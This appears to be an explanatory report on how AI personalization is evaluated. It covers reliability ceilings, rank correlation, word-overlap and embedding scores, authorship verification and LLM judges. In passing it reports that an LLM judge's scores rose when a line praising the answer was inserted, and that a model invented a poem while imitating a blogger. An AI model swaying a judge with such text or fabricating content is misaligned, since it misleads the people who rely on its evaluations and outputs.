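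Unreliable answers limit how well any model can score. Suppose that a person's questionnaire score X is their true score T plus a random error E. If T doesn't change between the two sessions and the errors are independent, test-retest reliability equals the share of the variance in X that comes from T. Random error adds to the variance of X without making X any more closely related to the model's estimate, so it pulls the correlation down. A model's estimates can be noisy too, and the full formula is:

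observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the person's scores × reliability of the model's scores)

A model that knew everybody's true scores would have a true correlation of 1. The table gives the highest correlation it could reach with the questionnaire:

| Reliability of the questionnaire | Model's scores contain no noise | Model's scores have a reliability of 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
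| 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.62 (their reliability), a perfect model's predictions would correlate with either set at about 0.79, the square root of 0.62. An observed correlation of 0.55 is therefore about 70% of the maximum. A perfect model would predict the second set of answers better than the first set does, because the first set also contains errors. An evaluator who treats 0.62 as the maximum will sometimes find a model that scores higher than should be possible.

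The formula works only if the errors are random. If Ana's priorities really changed over six weeks, the calculation would treat the change as noise. If she exaggerates her generosity in the same way every time, her answers will be reliable but wrong, and a model that reproduces the exaggeration will get credit for it.

The formula also applies to a single value compared across many people. For the order of one person's values, the evaluator needs to measure that order on two occasions and see how well the results agree.

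Papers often report a different kind of reliability, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items for a value agree in a single session. Schwartz and Cieciuch found an average of 0.70 across the nineteen values, but only 0.47 for humility. Alpha can be low partly because researchers deliberately use a few items to cover different sides of a value. It can't replace a retest, because it doesn't measure whether people would answer the same way next month.

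### Comparing two orders of values

The usual way to compare a model's output with a value profile is Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose Ana's five values, from most to least important, are caring, independence, security, achievement and power. A model puts them in a slightly different order:

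| Value | Ana's rank | Model's rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Independence | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Security | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Achievement | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Power | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With n values and no ties, the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n(n² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

The model gets this high score despite swapping Ana's top two values. If she had to choose between moving in with a sick parent and keeping her own flat, the model would probably predict the wrong choice. It would also score 0.8 if it put her top value first and made both swaps further down, which would do much less harm. An evaluator should therefore also report how often a model gets the person's top value right.

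With short lists, high scores can also occur by luck. Of the 120 ways to order five values, eight have a rank correlation of 0.8 or more with Ana's order, so a random guess would score that high about once in fifteen tries. One comparison is therefore very weak evidence, so an evaluator needs to average over many situations or many people.

### An experiment with real value profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh ran one of the most thorough experiments of this kind. They started with 959 people from a nationally representative American sample, all of whom had completed the 57-item questionnaire. From these they selected 152 profiles, eight for each of the nineteen values, choosing them to be as different from one another as possible.

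They then had language models write 1,501 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one, a photographer has won a six-month residency but also organises medicine deliveries for three elderly neighbours and helps with a sister's newborn twins. Each scenario ends with an open request for advice. The researchers kept 132 scenarios for the final test and paired each with every profile, which gave 20,064 responses for each method of personalization.

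In the full-profile condition, the prompt described how much the user prioritised each of the nineteen values. In targeted prompting, a language model judged how relevant each value was to the scenario, and the software multiplied that relevance by the user's centred score. The prompt then told the model to prioritise the two values with the highest results and play down up to two relevant values that the user ranked below average. The best method combined the targeted prompt with adapters, small sets of additional parameters that the researchers had trained to express one value each.

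The researchers gave another language model, GPT-4o-mini, definitions of the nineteen values and had it rate how strongly a response reflected each one, from 1 to 6. They told it to judge the recommendation and the reasoning and to ignore any mention of a value's name. They then calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the scenario.

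| What the model had | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| No personal data | 0.131 |
| Age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity | 0.133 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 |
| Targeted prompt and trained adapters | 0.522 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which is a reason to be wary of inferring a person's values from their age and background. However, the researchers had deliberately selected diverse profiles, which probably made typical answers less useful than they would be for a random group of people.

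It's more surprising that supplying two selected values worked better than supplying all nineteen. The full profile contained more information, so the 8-billion-parameter model, Llama 3.1, apparently had trouble identifying which values mattered. Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same pattern. These models are small by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the full profile.

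The best method worked better for some users than for others. Its rank correlation was 0.61 for users who put nature first and 0.41 for those who put power over others first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's cautious, prosocial defaults make some values harder to express. A good average can therefore hide poor results for people with unusual priorities.

People noticed much less of a change than the correlations might suggest. In a separate study, 51 participants rated the values expressed in responses from the unpersonalized model and from targeted prompting. Targeted prompting raised their ratings of the target values by only 0.19 points on a six-point scale, from 4.44 to 4.62 (both averages are rounded). Ratings of other values barely moved, so the change was largely limited to the target values. But participants gave values that were supposedly irrelevant to the scenario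 an average rating of 3.24, which suggests that people can find some trace of almost any value in advice.

The 0.19 is for the method that scored 0.372, not the one that scored 0.522. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left the adapters out of this study because fine-tuning might have changed the style of the responses, and participants might have reacted to that. This precaution was sensible, but it means that no human ratings confirm that the adapters' extra gain came from values rather than from features of the writing that GPT-4o-mini associates with those values.

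### Reading values from a text

All these correlations depend on the rater, GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings agreed moderately with the participants', with a correlation of 0.48 across 3,060 pairs of ratings. But half of the values that participants rated were ones a classifier had marked as irrelevant, so a rater could get some of that 0.48 by telling relevant values from irrelevant ones, even if it weren't very good at judging which of two relevant values has priority in a response.

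People also have trouble agreeing on which values a text expresses. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) had 1,079 Americans rate the values expressed in 5,211 posts from X. Although participants first completed some training and passed a short test, the average rank correlation between two people rating the same post was only 0.201. GPT-4o agreed with individual people slightly less, at 0.165. After fine-tuning on 600 posts that people had largely agreed about, the figure rose to 0.294, and a version that adjusted to each rater using 25 calibration questions reached 0.334.

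The absolute figures are low partly because rank correlation understates agreement on posts that express few values. If one rater sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other seventeen values are absent. If both see no values at all, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined, and Epstein and colleagues had to leave such pairs out. The comparison between people and models is more informative than either figure alone.

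Some of the disagreement comes from the raters' own values. For eight of the nineteen values, how strongly a rater held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. A rater who cares about achievement might read Ana's message about a friend's promotion as admiration for success, while another might see only affection for the friend. Evaluators should use several raters per text and not tell them what is in the person's profile.

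Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, tried to avoid the problem by not asking anybody which values a text expresses. They collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, Reddit or an advice column, and GPT-4o wrote five answers to each. An average of 46 people rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. They completed the 21-item values questionnaire afterwards, so that thinking about values wouldn't influence their ratings. If people who scored high on security tended to agree with an answer, the researchers linked that answer to security.

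By this standard, many existing labels look doubtful. Han and colleagues sampled two older datasets of texts labelled with values and found that only 5% of the sampled items in one and 10% in the other matched their labels. When they asked GPT-4o to write answers expressing a particular value, only 11.25% matched it. If that is right, a model can write text that sounds benevolent without appealing especially to benevolent people.

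These percentages probably exaggerate the problem. The short questionnaire has only two or three items per value, and GESIS reports an alpha of 0.40 for tradition across 29 countries, so even a perfectly labelled text could fail to show a clear correlation. People can also hold a value and dislike a clumsy argument for it.

Han and colleagues kept 549 correlations with an absolute size above 0.3, out of 5,200 combinations of answer and value. With 46 people per answer, about 220 combinations would pass that threshold by chance even if no answer were related to any value. Any single correlation could easily be a fluke, so an evaluator who wants to rely on particular items should test them again on new people.

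### Expressing a profile and inferring one

Even with a perfect rater, Poole and Jahanbakhsh's result wouldn't show that a model had learned anybody's values from their messages, because the model received the values in its prompt. In the best condition, the software had also picked which two values to express. The researchers say they weren't trying to predict users' choices. Their experiment measures how well a model can turn a known profile into advice, which is useful if Ana is willing to fill in a questionnaire. The style-copying model might also do this quite well once somebody told it that Ana puts caring first.

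To test whether a model can infer Ana's values, the evaluator must withhold her questionnaire answers. The model sees only her messages and tries to answer the 57 items as she would, and the evaluator scores its answers the same way as hers. The evaluator then compares the model's profile with the average profile for people of Ana's background and with the profile the model produces from Ben's messages. If the average profile has a rank correlation of 0.60 with Ana's and the model's profile reaches 0.62, her messages have added very little. If the model produces nearly the same profile from Ben's messages, it has probably ignored the messages altogether.

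The evaluator can then ask the model for advice twice, once with the profile the model inferred and once with Ana's real one. If the advice is good only with the real profile, the model failed to infer her values correctly. If it's poor with both, the model can't apply her values even when it has been given them, and collecting more of her messages is unlikely to help.

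## Scoring shared wording and writing style

Many tests of personalization don't measure the person's values at all. An evaluator asks a model to write its own version of something the person wrote, called the reference text, and scores how similar the two are. These tests are easy to set up because a personal record already contains the reference texts.

### Counting shared words

The best-known scores of this kind come from translation and summarising. Researchers used to have committees of people rate machine translations, which was expensive and hard to repeat. *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes a cheaper score, BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's translation matches translations by professionals. The professional translations can be reused, so each later evaluation takes seconds. When three systems and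 two people translated Chinese documents into English, BLEU scores for the translations correlated at 0.99 with English speakers' ratings.

BLEU starts with the share of words in the machine's text that also occur in a reference text. It then finds the same share for sequences of two, three and four words. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference, so a machine can't score well by repeating "the". If p₁ to p₄ are the four shares:

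BLEU = length penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The length penalty is 1 unless the machine's text is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score.

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced a family of similar scores for summaries. The simplest, ROUGE-1, is the share of words in the reference text that the model's text also contains. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

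Suppose a friend asks Ana what she would do about a job offer in another city. She writes, "I would turn the job down because my parents need me nearby." One model's version is "I would take the job even though my parents need me nearby." Another model's is "Family comes first, so no, they can hire someone else."

Ana's sentence has 12 words. The first model's sentence contains nine of them (I, would, the, job, my, parents, need, me, nearby), so its ROUGE-1 is 9/12, or 0.75. The second model's sentence contains none of them and scores 0. For BLEU, the four shares for the first model's sentence are 9/12, 6/11, 3/10 and 2/9. The sentence is as long as Ana's, so there is no penalty, and its BLEU is 0.41.

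| Model's version | Decision | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I would take the job even though my parents need me nearby" | Accepts | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| "Family comes first, so no, they can hire someone else" | Declines | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model that predicted the opposite of Ana's decision scores higher on all three measures. Some papers, such as *PLUME* (2026), also report METEOR, which gives credit for synonyms and for other forms of the same word. That wouldn't help the second model, because "they can hire someone else" isn't a synonym for anything Ana wrote.

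This example is extreme, and a model that understands Ana's reasons will often mention her parents and earn some points for it. But more examples won't remove the problem, because reversing a decision usually takes only a word or two, while the same decision can be worded in hundreds of ways.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Developers train the software that produces embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity:

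cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common.

An embedding score would give "Family comes first" some credit for its meaning, but it would probably also give plenty of credit to the reversal, which is about the same job and parents. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) argues that embedding scores can't capture preferences specific to one user or allow for several good answers to the same request. Ana might decline with a joke one day and an explanation the next, but a single reference text contains only one of these.

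### How personalization benchmarks adopted these scores

The LaMP benchmark (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) made ROUGE a standard choice for personalization. Three of its seven tasks have definite answers, such as how many stars a user gave a product. The other four involve writing news headlines, titles of research papers, email subject lines and paraphrased tweets. For these, the correct output is whatever the user wrote, and *LaMP* follows earlier work in scoring the model's version with ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

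They compared a fine-tuned model, FlanT5-base, with and without items from the user's record:

| Writing task | ROUGE-1 without the record | ROUGE-1 with the record |
|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 0.153 | 0.186 |
| Titles of research papers | 0.418 | 0.450 |
| Email subject lines | 0.379 | 0.587 |
| Paraphrased tweets | 0.509 | 0.528 |

Giving the model one item drawn at random from all users' records raised its email score to 0.473, nearly half of the full gain. Much of the improvement may have come from seeing what subject lines in that collection look like.

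Word overlap suits these tasks fairly well because the article or tweet largely determines the content and leaves mainly the wording open. Translation is similar. But nothing in the question about Ana's job offer determines whether she accepts, so a high ROUGE score on headlines is no evidence that a model could predict her answer.

Researchers still report these scores. *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L on three of LaMP's writing tasks. *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) also reports them, but rates content and presentation separately so that the right tone can't make up for poor content.

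### Identifying the author

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts, and forensic linguists do it in criminal cases. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) describes the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too, but linguists could tell his writing from hers because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose.

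One traditional method counts function words, such as "the", "but" and "of", which people use regardless of topic. Suppose Ana uses "I", "but" and "the" 6, 3 and 2 times per hundred words, and a model's text uses them 3, 1 and 6 times. The cosine similarity between the two sets of counts is (18 + 3 + 12) / (7 × 6.78), or about 0.70, which is high for such different habits. Counts are never negative, and everybody uses the common words a lot, so even unrelated writers score high.

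LUAR (Learning Universal Authorship Representations) is a newer method that produces embeddings in which texts by the same author are close together and texts by different authors are far apart. Its developers trained it on Reddit, and *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) describes a version trained on over 300 million comments from a million users.

*Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) notes that LUAR relies on content, such as the topics an author prefers, as well as style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that completely separating style from topic may be impossible. If Ana often writes about her parents, a text that mentions them may score higher for that reason. The higher score wouldn't show that the text reflects her values, because she could write about her parents just as often whether she wanted to be close to them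 or get away from them.

### An experiment with fifty bloggers

Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, compared several of these measures on the same texts. The experiment used posts by 50 bloggers, each with at least 250 posts. A language model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote new posts from neutral summaries of real ones, using four methods:

- The control method gave the model only the summary.
- The samples method added five of the blogger's posts and an instruction to match their style.
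- The profile method had the model describe the blogger's style first, then write from the description alone.
- The contrast method gave the model the blogger's posts, posts by three other people to avoid imitating, and figures such as average sentence length.

With five summaries per blogger, this produced 1,000 texts.

Sawant scored the new texts with LUAR, with the cosine similarity of 60 function words, and with a second language model as judge. The judge read ten of a blogger's posts and listed five traits of their style as yes-or-no questions. It then checked how many each new text had. Separately, it decided whether the blogger could have written the text.

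Real posts provided two reference points for each measure: the similarity between posts by the same blogger and the similarity between posts by different bloggers.

| Texts | LUAR | Traits present | Judged same author | Function words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.484 | 0.384 | 22% | 0.741 |
| Samples | 0.508 | 0.433 | 31% | 0.749 |
| Profile | 0.502 | 0.542 | 29% | 0.761 |
| Contrast | 0.494 | 0.447 | 36% | 0.752 |
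| Real posts, same blogger | 0.756 | 0.427 | 30% | 0.742 |
| Real posts, different bloggers | 0.626 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.695 |

When LUAR compared sets of five posts by real bloggers, it scored a same-author pair above a different-author pair 96% of the time. Yet by LUAR's scores, imitations from all four methods resembled the target blogger less than a different person's posts did. The imitations averaged between 0.484 and 0.508, compared with 0.626 for two different people. The best method scored only 0.024 above the control, and each average had a margin of error of about 0.02.

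The function-word scores look much better, but a model can apparently score about 0.74 by writing ordinary English. The control had no information about the blogger's style and scored 0.741, while the blogger's own posts scored 0.742.

Texts from the profile method had 54.2% of the listed traits, while the bloggers' real posts had only 42.7%. The higher score doesn't mean the imitations were more like the bloggers than their own posts were. Sawant explains that the judge and the profile method did nearly the same thing, since each had a language model read some posts and list what stood out. The generated texts then showed those features consistently, whereas real people don't use all their habits in every post.

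The trait lists also changed from one run to the next. The judge listed traits three times for each of ten bloggers, and the average overlap between two lists for the same blogger was 0.22, measured as the number of shared traits divided by the number of distinct traits across both lists. Two lists of five traits with two in common would score 0.25.

Across the 1,000 texts, the correlations between LUAR, the trait score and the function-word score were all below 0.07. With ROUGE-L included, the highest correlation was still only 0.17. Sawant concludes that the measures capture different things. That is probably right, but noise must explain some of the low correlation. LUAR was much less accurate with single posts, ranking only 76% of pairs correctly, and the trait lists changed from one run to the next. Either way, which method does best depends on the measure. The profile method does best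 on the trait score, the contrast method does best on the same-author judgment, and LUAR scores differ little between methods.

In an earlier version, the prompt contained the first sentence of the real post instead of a neutral summary. The judge then accepted 50% of the control texts as the blogger's work, compared with 22% with summaries, because the first sentence had revealed the blogger's vocabulary and punctuation. This leak also made adding five sample posts appear to lower the trait score by 0.080, whereas with summaries it raised the score by 0.049. An evaluator who tests a model of Ana by having it finish her half-written messages would run into the same problem.

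### Whether LUAR penalises machine text

LUAR might give these texts low scores because a machine wrote them. Its developers trained it on human writing, and *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (2026) notes that style features learned from human authors also help to detect machine text. The blog experiment is consistent with this explanation. Generated texts imitating different bloggers averaged 0.858 in similarity to one another, but only 0.522 in similarity to real texts.

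Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, gives three replies. Within the generated texts, LUAR distinguished between the bloggers the model was imitating, ranking pairs correctly 91.8% of the time. Similarity also fell by degrees, from 0.918 between texts by Qwen to 0.753 between texts by Qwen and GLM-4, another model, and 0.45 to 0.49 between generated and real texts. Finally, the methods differed more when GLM-4 generated the texts, with scores from 0.417 to 0.576, so LUAR can detect differences between methods.

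These replies show that LUAR detects more than whether a machine wrote the text. LUAR could still penalize machine text, because lowering every machine text's score by the same amount would leave the differences between those texts intact. Topic may also have helped LUAR tell the imitations apart, since the model wrote each blogger's texts from summaries of that blogger's posts. The real posts were spontaneous, whereas the model was told to write two or three paragraphs on a given subject, and Sawant acknowledges that this difference in format may have widened the gap.

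A fairer test compares the same generated texts with two sets of real posts. Their average similarity was 0.497 with posts by the blogger the model was imitating and 0.459 with posts by other bloggers. If being machine-written lowers the scores, it should lower both by roughly the same amount. The difference between them is 0.038, about 30% of the 0.130 difference between same-author and different-author scores for real posts (0.756 minus 0.626). Some of the 0.038 probably comes from topic too, because the average includes the control texts.

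So it is doubtful that the imitations are less like the blogger's writing than a stranger's is, but they captured only a small part of the blogger's individual style. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people, then tested the results with six verification methods, including LUAR. The imitations generally failed to pass as those people's writing, which is consistent with the blogger result. Some of the methods were better at rejecting GPT-4o's imitations than at rejecting texts by other people, partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary. This supports the suspicion that verification methods react to signs of machine writing as well as to differences in personal style.

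### Other writers and newer models

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested six language models on 400 everyday authors, generating more than 40,000 texts per model. Each model received a summary of a real text and five samples of the author's writing. As a baseline, four of the models also wrote from the summary alone. The researchers trained verification models to decide whether the same person had written the generated text and the real one. These verification models were right 88% to 91% of the time on human texts.

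| Kind of writing | Accepted as the author's, with five samples | Accepted with no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Reddit posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The near-perfect news result is weak evidence of imitation, because the last column shows that models that had never seen the journalist's writing did almost as well. The verification models were probably responding mostly to topic and to the conventions of news writing. The blog scores are low, but writing samples roughly doubled them, which is better evidence that the models picked up something personal.

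Going from two samples to ten barely changed the scores. Wang and colleagues used embedding similarity only to check that the texts had the right content. It was 0.74 to 0.76 without samples and 0.75 to 0.78 with them, so it would be nearly useless for detecting whether a model had learned anything about the author.

The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and Qwen 3 32B is small. *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) included some newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and covered ten languages. Models rewrote a text in the style of another text, and native speakers rated the match from 0 to 4, with an average of 1.53. Imitating a style from a sample still seems hard for models, though the best current ones may do better.

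### How well the scores detect style

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested the scores themselves. Each of their 636 examples had a reference text and two candidates, and a score was correct if it favored the candidate closer in style to the reference. Guessing would be right half the time. In the easiest version, the wrong candidate was a different kind of writing, such as a song lyric instead of an email. In the next, it was the same kind of writing by another author. In the hardest, a model wrote both candidates but was given a sample of the reference author's writing for only one.

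| Score | Different kind of writing | Different author | Machine text with and without a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance, an embedding trained on style | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| Weighted vote of several scores | 96.7% | 80.2% | 69.3% |

The last column is closest to an evaluator's work and has the worst results, though these results may understate how good the scores are. The test counts the text written with a sample as the right answer, but if the model failed to use the sample, neither text is closer to the author. Even human raters, in a small check, agreed on just 64% of judgments about style and 78% about content.

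BLEU did surprisingly well compared with the embedding trained specifically on style. Jangra and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain enough words for word counts to reflect an author's habits. All the scores had trouble with short texts such as Reddit comments, and most of Ana's messages are five words long.

Jangra and de Wynter compared 32 measures with human ratings and found that style was harder to score than factual accuracy, copied content or usefulness. The best measure had a correlation of about 0.40 with the human style ratings. Two leading models used as judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had correlations of only 0.07 and 0.10.

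Fitting the measures to human ratings made them much better at predicting those ratings. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average rating and 1 means predicting the consensus as well as one human rater does, the best single measure reached 0.43 and all of them combined reached 0.78. One of the best single measures was an ordinary embedding whose raw correlation with style was just 0.07. That average was low because the embedding's scores rose with the human ratings in most languages but fell in Frisian and Japanese. An evaluator therefore needs ratings from people who can recognize good imitation in the language and kind of writing being tested.

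### Why style scores say little about values

An evaluator can make a decent case that a model writes like Ana by using those ratings along with scores for her own texts, other people's texts and a model without the record. The scores also help in designing other tests, because the evaluator can check that a refusal and an acceptance sound equally like her before asking which one a model predicts.

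A model can score high and still get Ana's values completely wrong. The reversed answer about the job has the same rhythm, the same plain vocabulary and nearly the same function words as what Ana wrote.

A low score is also poor evidence that a model hasn't learned Ana's values. The learned-values model might weigh every job offer as she would but explain its answers in the smooth paragraphs of a chatbot. The models in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiment never saw their users' writing, so they couldn't imitate it, yet some of their advice matched the users' value profiles fairly well.

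Style scores such as LUAR also don't distinguish between very different kinds of mistakes. One of Sawant's bloggers posted religious poems with the poet's name. The profile method produced a post about an anonymous poem found in an old prayer book, which the model had made up. Someone who cares about honesty or tradition might mind that invention far more than a misplaced comma.

An evaluator who still wants to use a similarity score as evidence about values can first test it on fifty of Ana's real decisions. The evaluator writes two versions of each, one that reverses the decision with as few changes as possible and one that keeps the decision and her reason but changes the wording. If the score tracks her decisions, it should be higher for the second version. On the job offer, ROUGE-1 instead gives the reversal 0.75 and the reworded version 0.

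## Using a language model as judge

Many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares texts in place of a human rater, because it can read for meaning. A good model wouldn't confuse "I would turn the job down" with "I would take the job", even though they share most of their words. A judge can also follow instructions such as "ignore the tone" and rate thousands of replies cheaply.

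It's harder to find out what the ratings depend on. If an evaluator asks whether a reply reflects Ana's values, the judge will usually return a rating even when the reply contains no evidence about them, and that rating may depend mostly on the jokes.

### Comparing with what the person wrote

If a reference text exists, the judge can compare the model's version with it. *ExPerT* (Salemi, Killingback and Zamani, 2025) makes this comparison in steps. A language model splits each text into "aspects", the separate points it makes. It pairs each aspect with the most similar one in the other text, if there is one. For each pair, it decides whether the content matches and whether the writing style matches.

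In the version that worked best, a pair scores 1 if both match, 0.5 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Recall (R) is the average score across the aspects of the person's text, and precision (P) is the average across the aspects of the model's text. Aspects without a partner score 0. The final score is F = 2PR/(P + R).

Ana's sentence "I would turn the job down because my parents need me nearby" has two aspects, the decision and the reason. The reversed version, "I would take the job even though my parents need me nearby", has the same two. If the judge finds that the style matches in both pairs but the content matches only in the pair about her parents, the decision pair scores 0.5 and the parents pair scores 1, so F is 0.75.

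The faithful version, "Family comes first, so no, they can hire someone else", has a third, unmatched aspect. If the judge accepts the content of the first two aspects but not their style, R is 0.5, P is 0.33 and F is 0.40, so the reversed decision scores higher, as it did with word overlap. If the evaluator counts only content, the reversal scores 0.5 and the faithful version scores 0.8. Anyone interested in values should therefore report the content score separately.

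To test their method, Salemi and colleagues showed annotators two generated texts along with the user's real one, and asked which was closer in content and style. The method agreed with the annotators in 74 of 100 cases, compared with 69 for an ordinary LLM judge and 50 for ROUGE-L, which is no better than guessing. Judging only content gave agreement in 71 cases, and judging only style in 62. The researchers included only cases where the measures disagreed, so these figures probably understate how well each measure would do on a random sample.

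They also replaced some users' profiles with other people's. The average score fell steadily as the share of wrong profiles rose, so the score depends on having the right person's profile. The profile could matter because it shows the person's style, their usual topics or their opinions.

Ordinary judges can also have much cruder problems. With Gemma 2 27B as the judge, swapping the order of two texts changed the verdict in 88% of cases, and adding a sentence that called the answer the best possible raised the answer's score by 12.9% on average. Gemma 2 is an old model and current judges are probably less susceptible, but running every comparison in both orders is a simple precaution.

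### Rating against a profile

Often the evaluator has no reference text, because nobody has asked Ana the question yet. The evaluator can instead give the judge a description of her and ask which of two replies she would prefer. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) found this unreliable, largely because descriptions often lack the information the judge needs. For example, a description that gives only Ana's age and occupation provides little basis for predicting whether she would move for a job.

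Asking judges to state their certainty helped. They were right more than 80% of the time when their certainty was high. Across all cases, they did about as well as human raters who were also guessing what somebody else would prefer. That is a fairly weak standard, since a stranger who had few details about Ana wouldn't know her priorities either. An evaluator should let the judge decline to answer, and report how often it does.

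A longer description may contain mistakes. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a language model list lasting facts about users from their chatbot conversations, then asked hired annotators whether the conversations supported each fact. An additional 22% of the facts were problematic when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. The most common fault among the uncertain cases was overgeneralisation, such as inferring from one translation request that a user was learning French.

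The same thing could happen with values. A model might read Ana's refusals and write "not ambitious" in her profile. The judge would then give high ratings to replies that suit an unambitious person, and the evaluator would see good scores for a model that had misunderstood her.

### Separate ratings for style, intent and values

If the evaluator asks the judge only how much a reply resembles Ana's, a good imitation of her jokes can make up for the wrong decision in the score. Rating style and values separately makes this easier to notice. Zhu and colleagues have their judge do this, and also rate intent, which is what the reply asserts or does in the conversation, such as conceding a point or challenging someone.

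If Ana turns down a Sunday shift with a joke about her mother's cooking, the joke is style, the refusal is intent, and putting her parents before work is a value.

Their judge can also mark a dimension as not applicable, which is important because a short reply may not reveal any values. Some texts in their experiment are US Supreme Court justices' questions, which average about 17 words.

A judge asked for separate ratings may not keep them separate. People who mark essays are prone to a halo effect, in which their overall impression of an essay affects their marks for each quality. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tests language models for the same problem.

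Language models seem to judge better when asked narrow questions. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) compares rating a response's overall fit to a persona with rating one dimension of that fit at a time. With Qwen as the judge on a difficult set of personas, the overall rating scored 0.72 at telling personas apart, where 0.5 is guessing. Rating only the response's stance toward other people raised this to 0.79, but rating only its language style gave 0.77. A judge can therefore identify the right persona from style almost as well as from stance, so success at this task is weak evidence that its ratings reflect anything deeper than style.

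Judges may also be better at rating style than at rating whether a text suits a person. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026), a judge's scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 for style and 0.70 for fit with the user. Leading models did far worse at judging style in Jangra and de Wynter's tests, but the tasks were very different. The 0.86 and 0.70 come from averages over many texts, which removes much of the noise, and the styles were explicit ones such as "concise", which are much easier to recognize than a particular person's style.

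### Imitating one particular rater

Another approach is to build a judge that predicts one person's ratings. *PersonaJudge* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,200 judgments from 32 trained annotators, who compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness. They could choose either response or "neutral". Afterwards they watched a replay of their decisions and explained them aloud.

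The researchers then gave a model one to eight of a person's judgments as examples. The model first predicted whether the person would have a preference and, if so, which response they would choose.

| What the examples contained | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judgments and spoken explanations | 50.5% | 53.7% |
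| Judgments and a log of clicks and viewing times | 45.7% | 49.2% |

Explanations helped more than judgments alone, while the log of clicks made the predictions worse. In the best setup, a person's own examples raised accuracy by 9.9 points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. Another person's examples helped far less, so the gain didn't come just from seeing how the task works.

Even so, the method didn't beat a rule that always guesses the person's most common answer. People differ a lot in how often they answer "neutral", and their rates on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.73. A judge could improve by learning this habit without learning anything about why the person prefers one response to another. When people disagreed with the group, the judge predicted their exact answer about 36% of the time, little better than picking one of three answers at random.

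An evaluator could build a judge like this for Ana from drafts she has accepted and rejected. If her choices depend on tone, the judge's ratings will too. The judge would then rate drafts much as Ana does, but it could still be a poor measure of whether they reflect her values.

### HumanLM and training on inferred values

Judges can also provide the training signal for a model. Wu and colleagues' HumanLM trains a model to infer what lies behind a person's words instead of copying them.

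The researchers started with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Given a user's profile and something like a news story, the model writes short descriptions of the user's likely belief, goal, value, stance, emotion or way of communicating. A judge, GPT-5-mini, compares several descriptions with the user's real reply and scores each from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write descriptions that score well. They also used scores for complete replies. When tested, the model reasons about the user's stance, values and so on before writing its reply.

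Scoring several descriptions together is important because, when the judge scored them one at a time, it could give full marks both to "direct, without explanation" and to a more accurate description of how the person mocked politicians with sarcasm.

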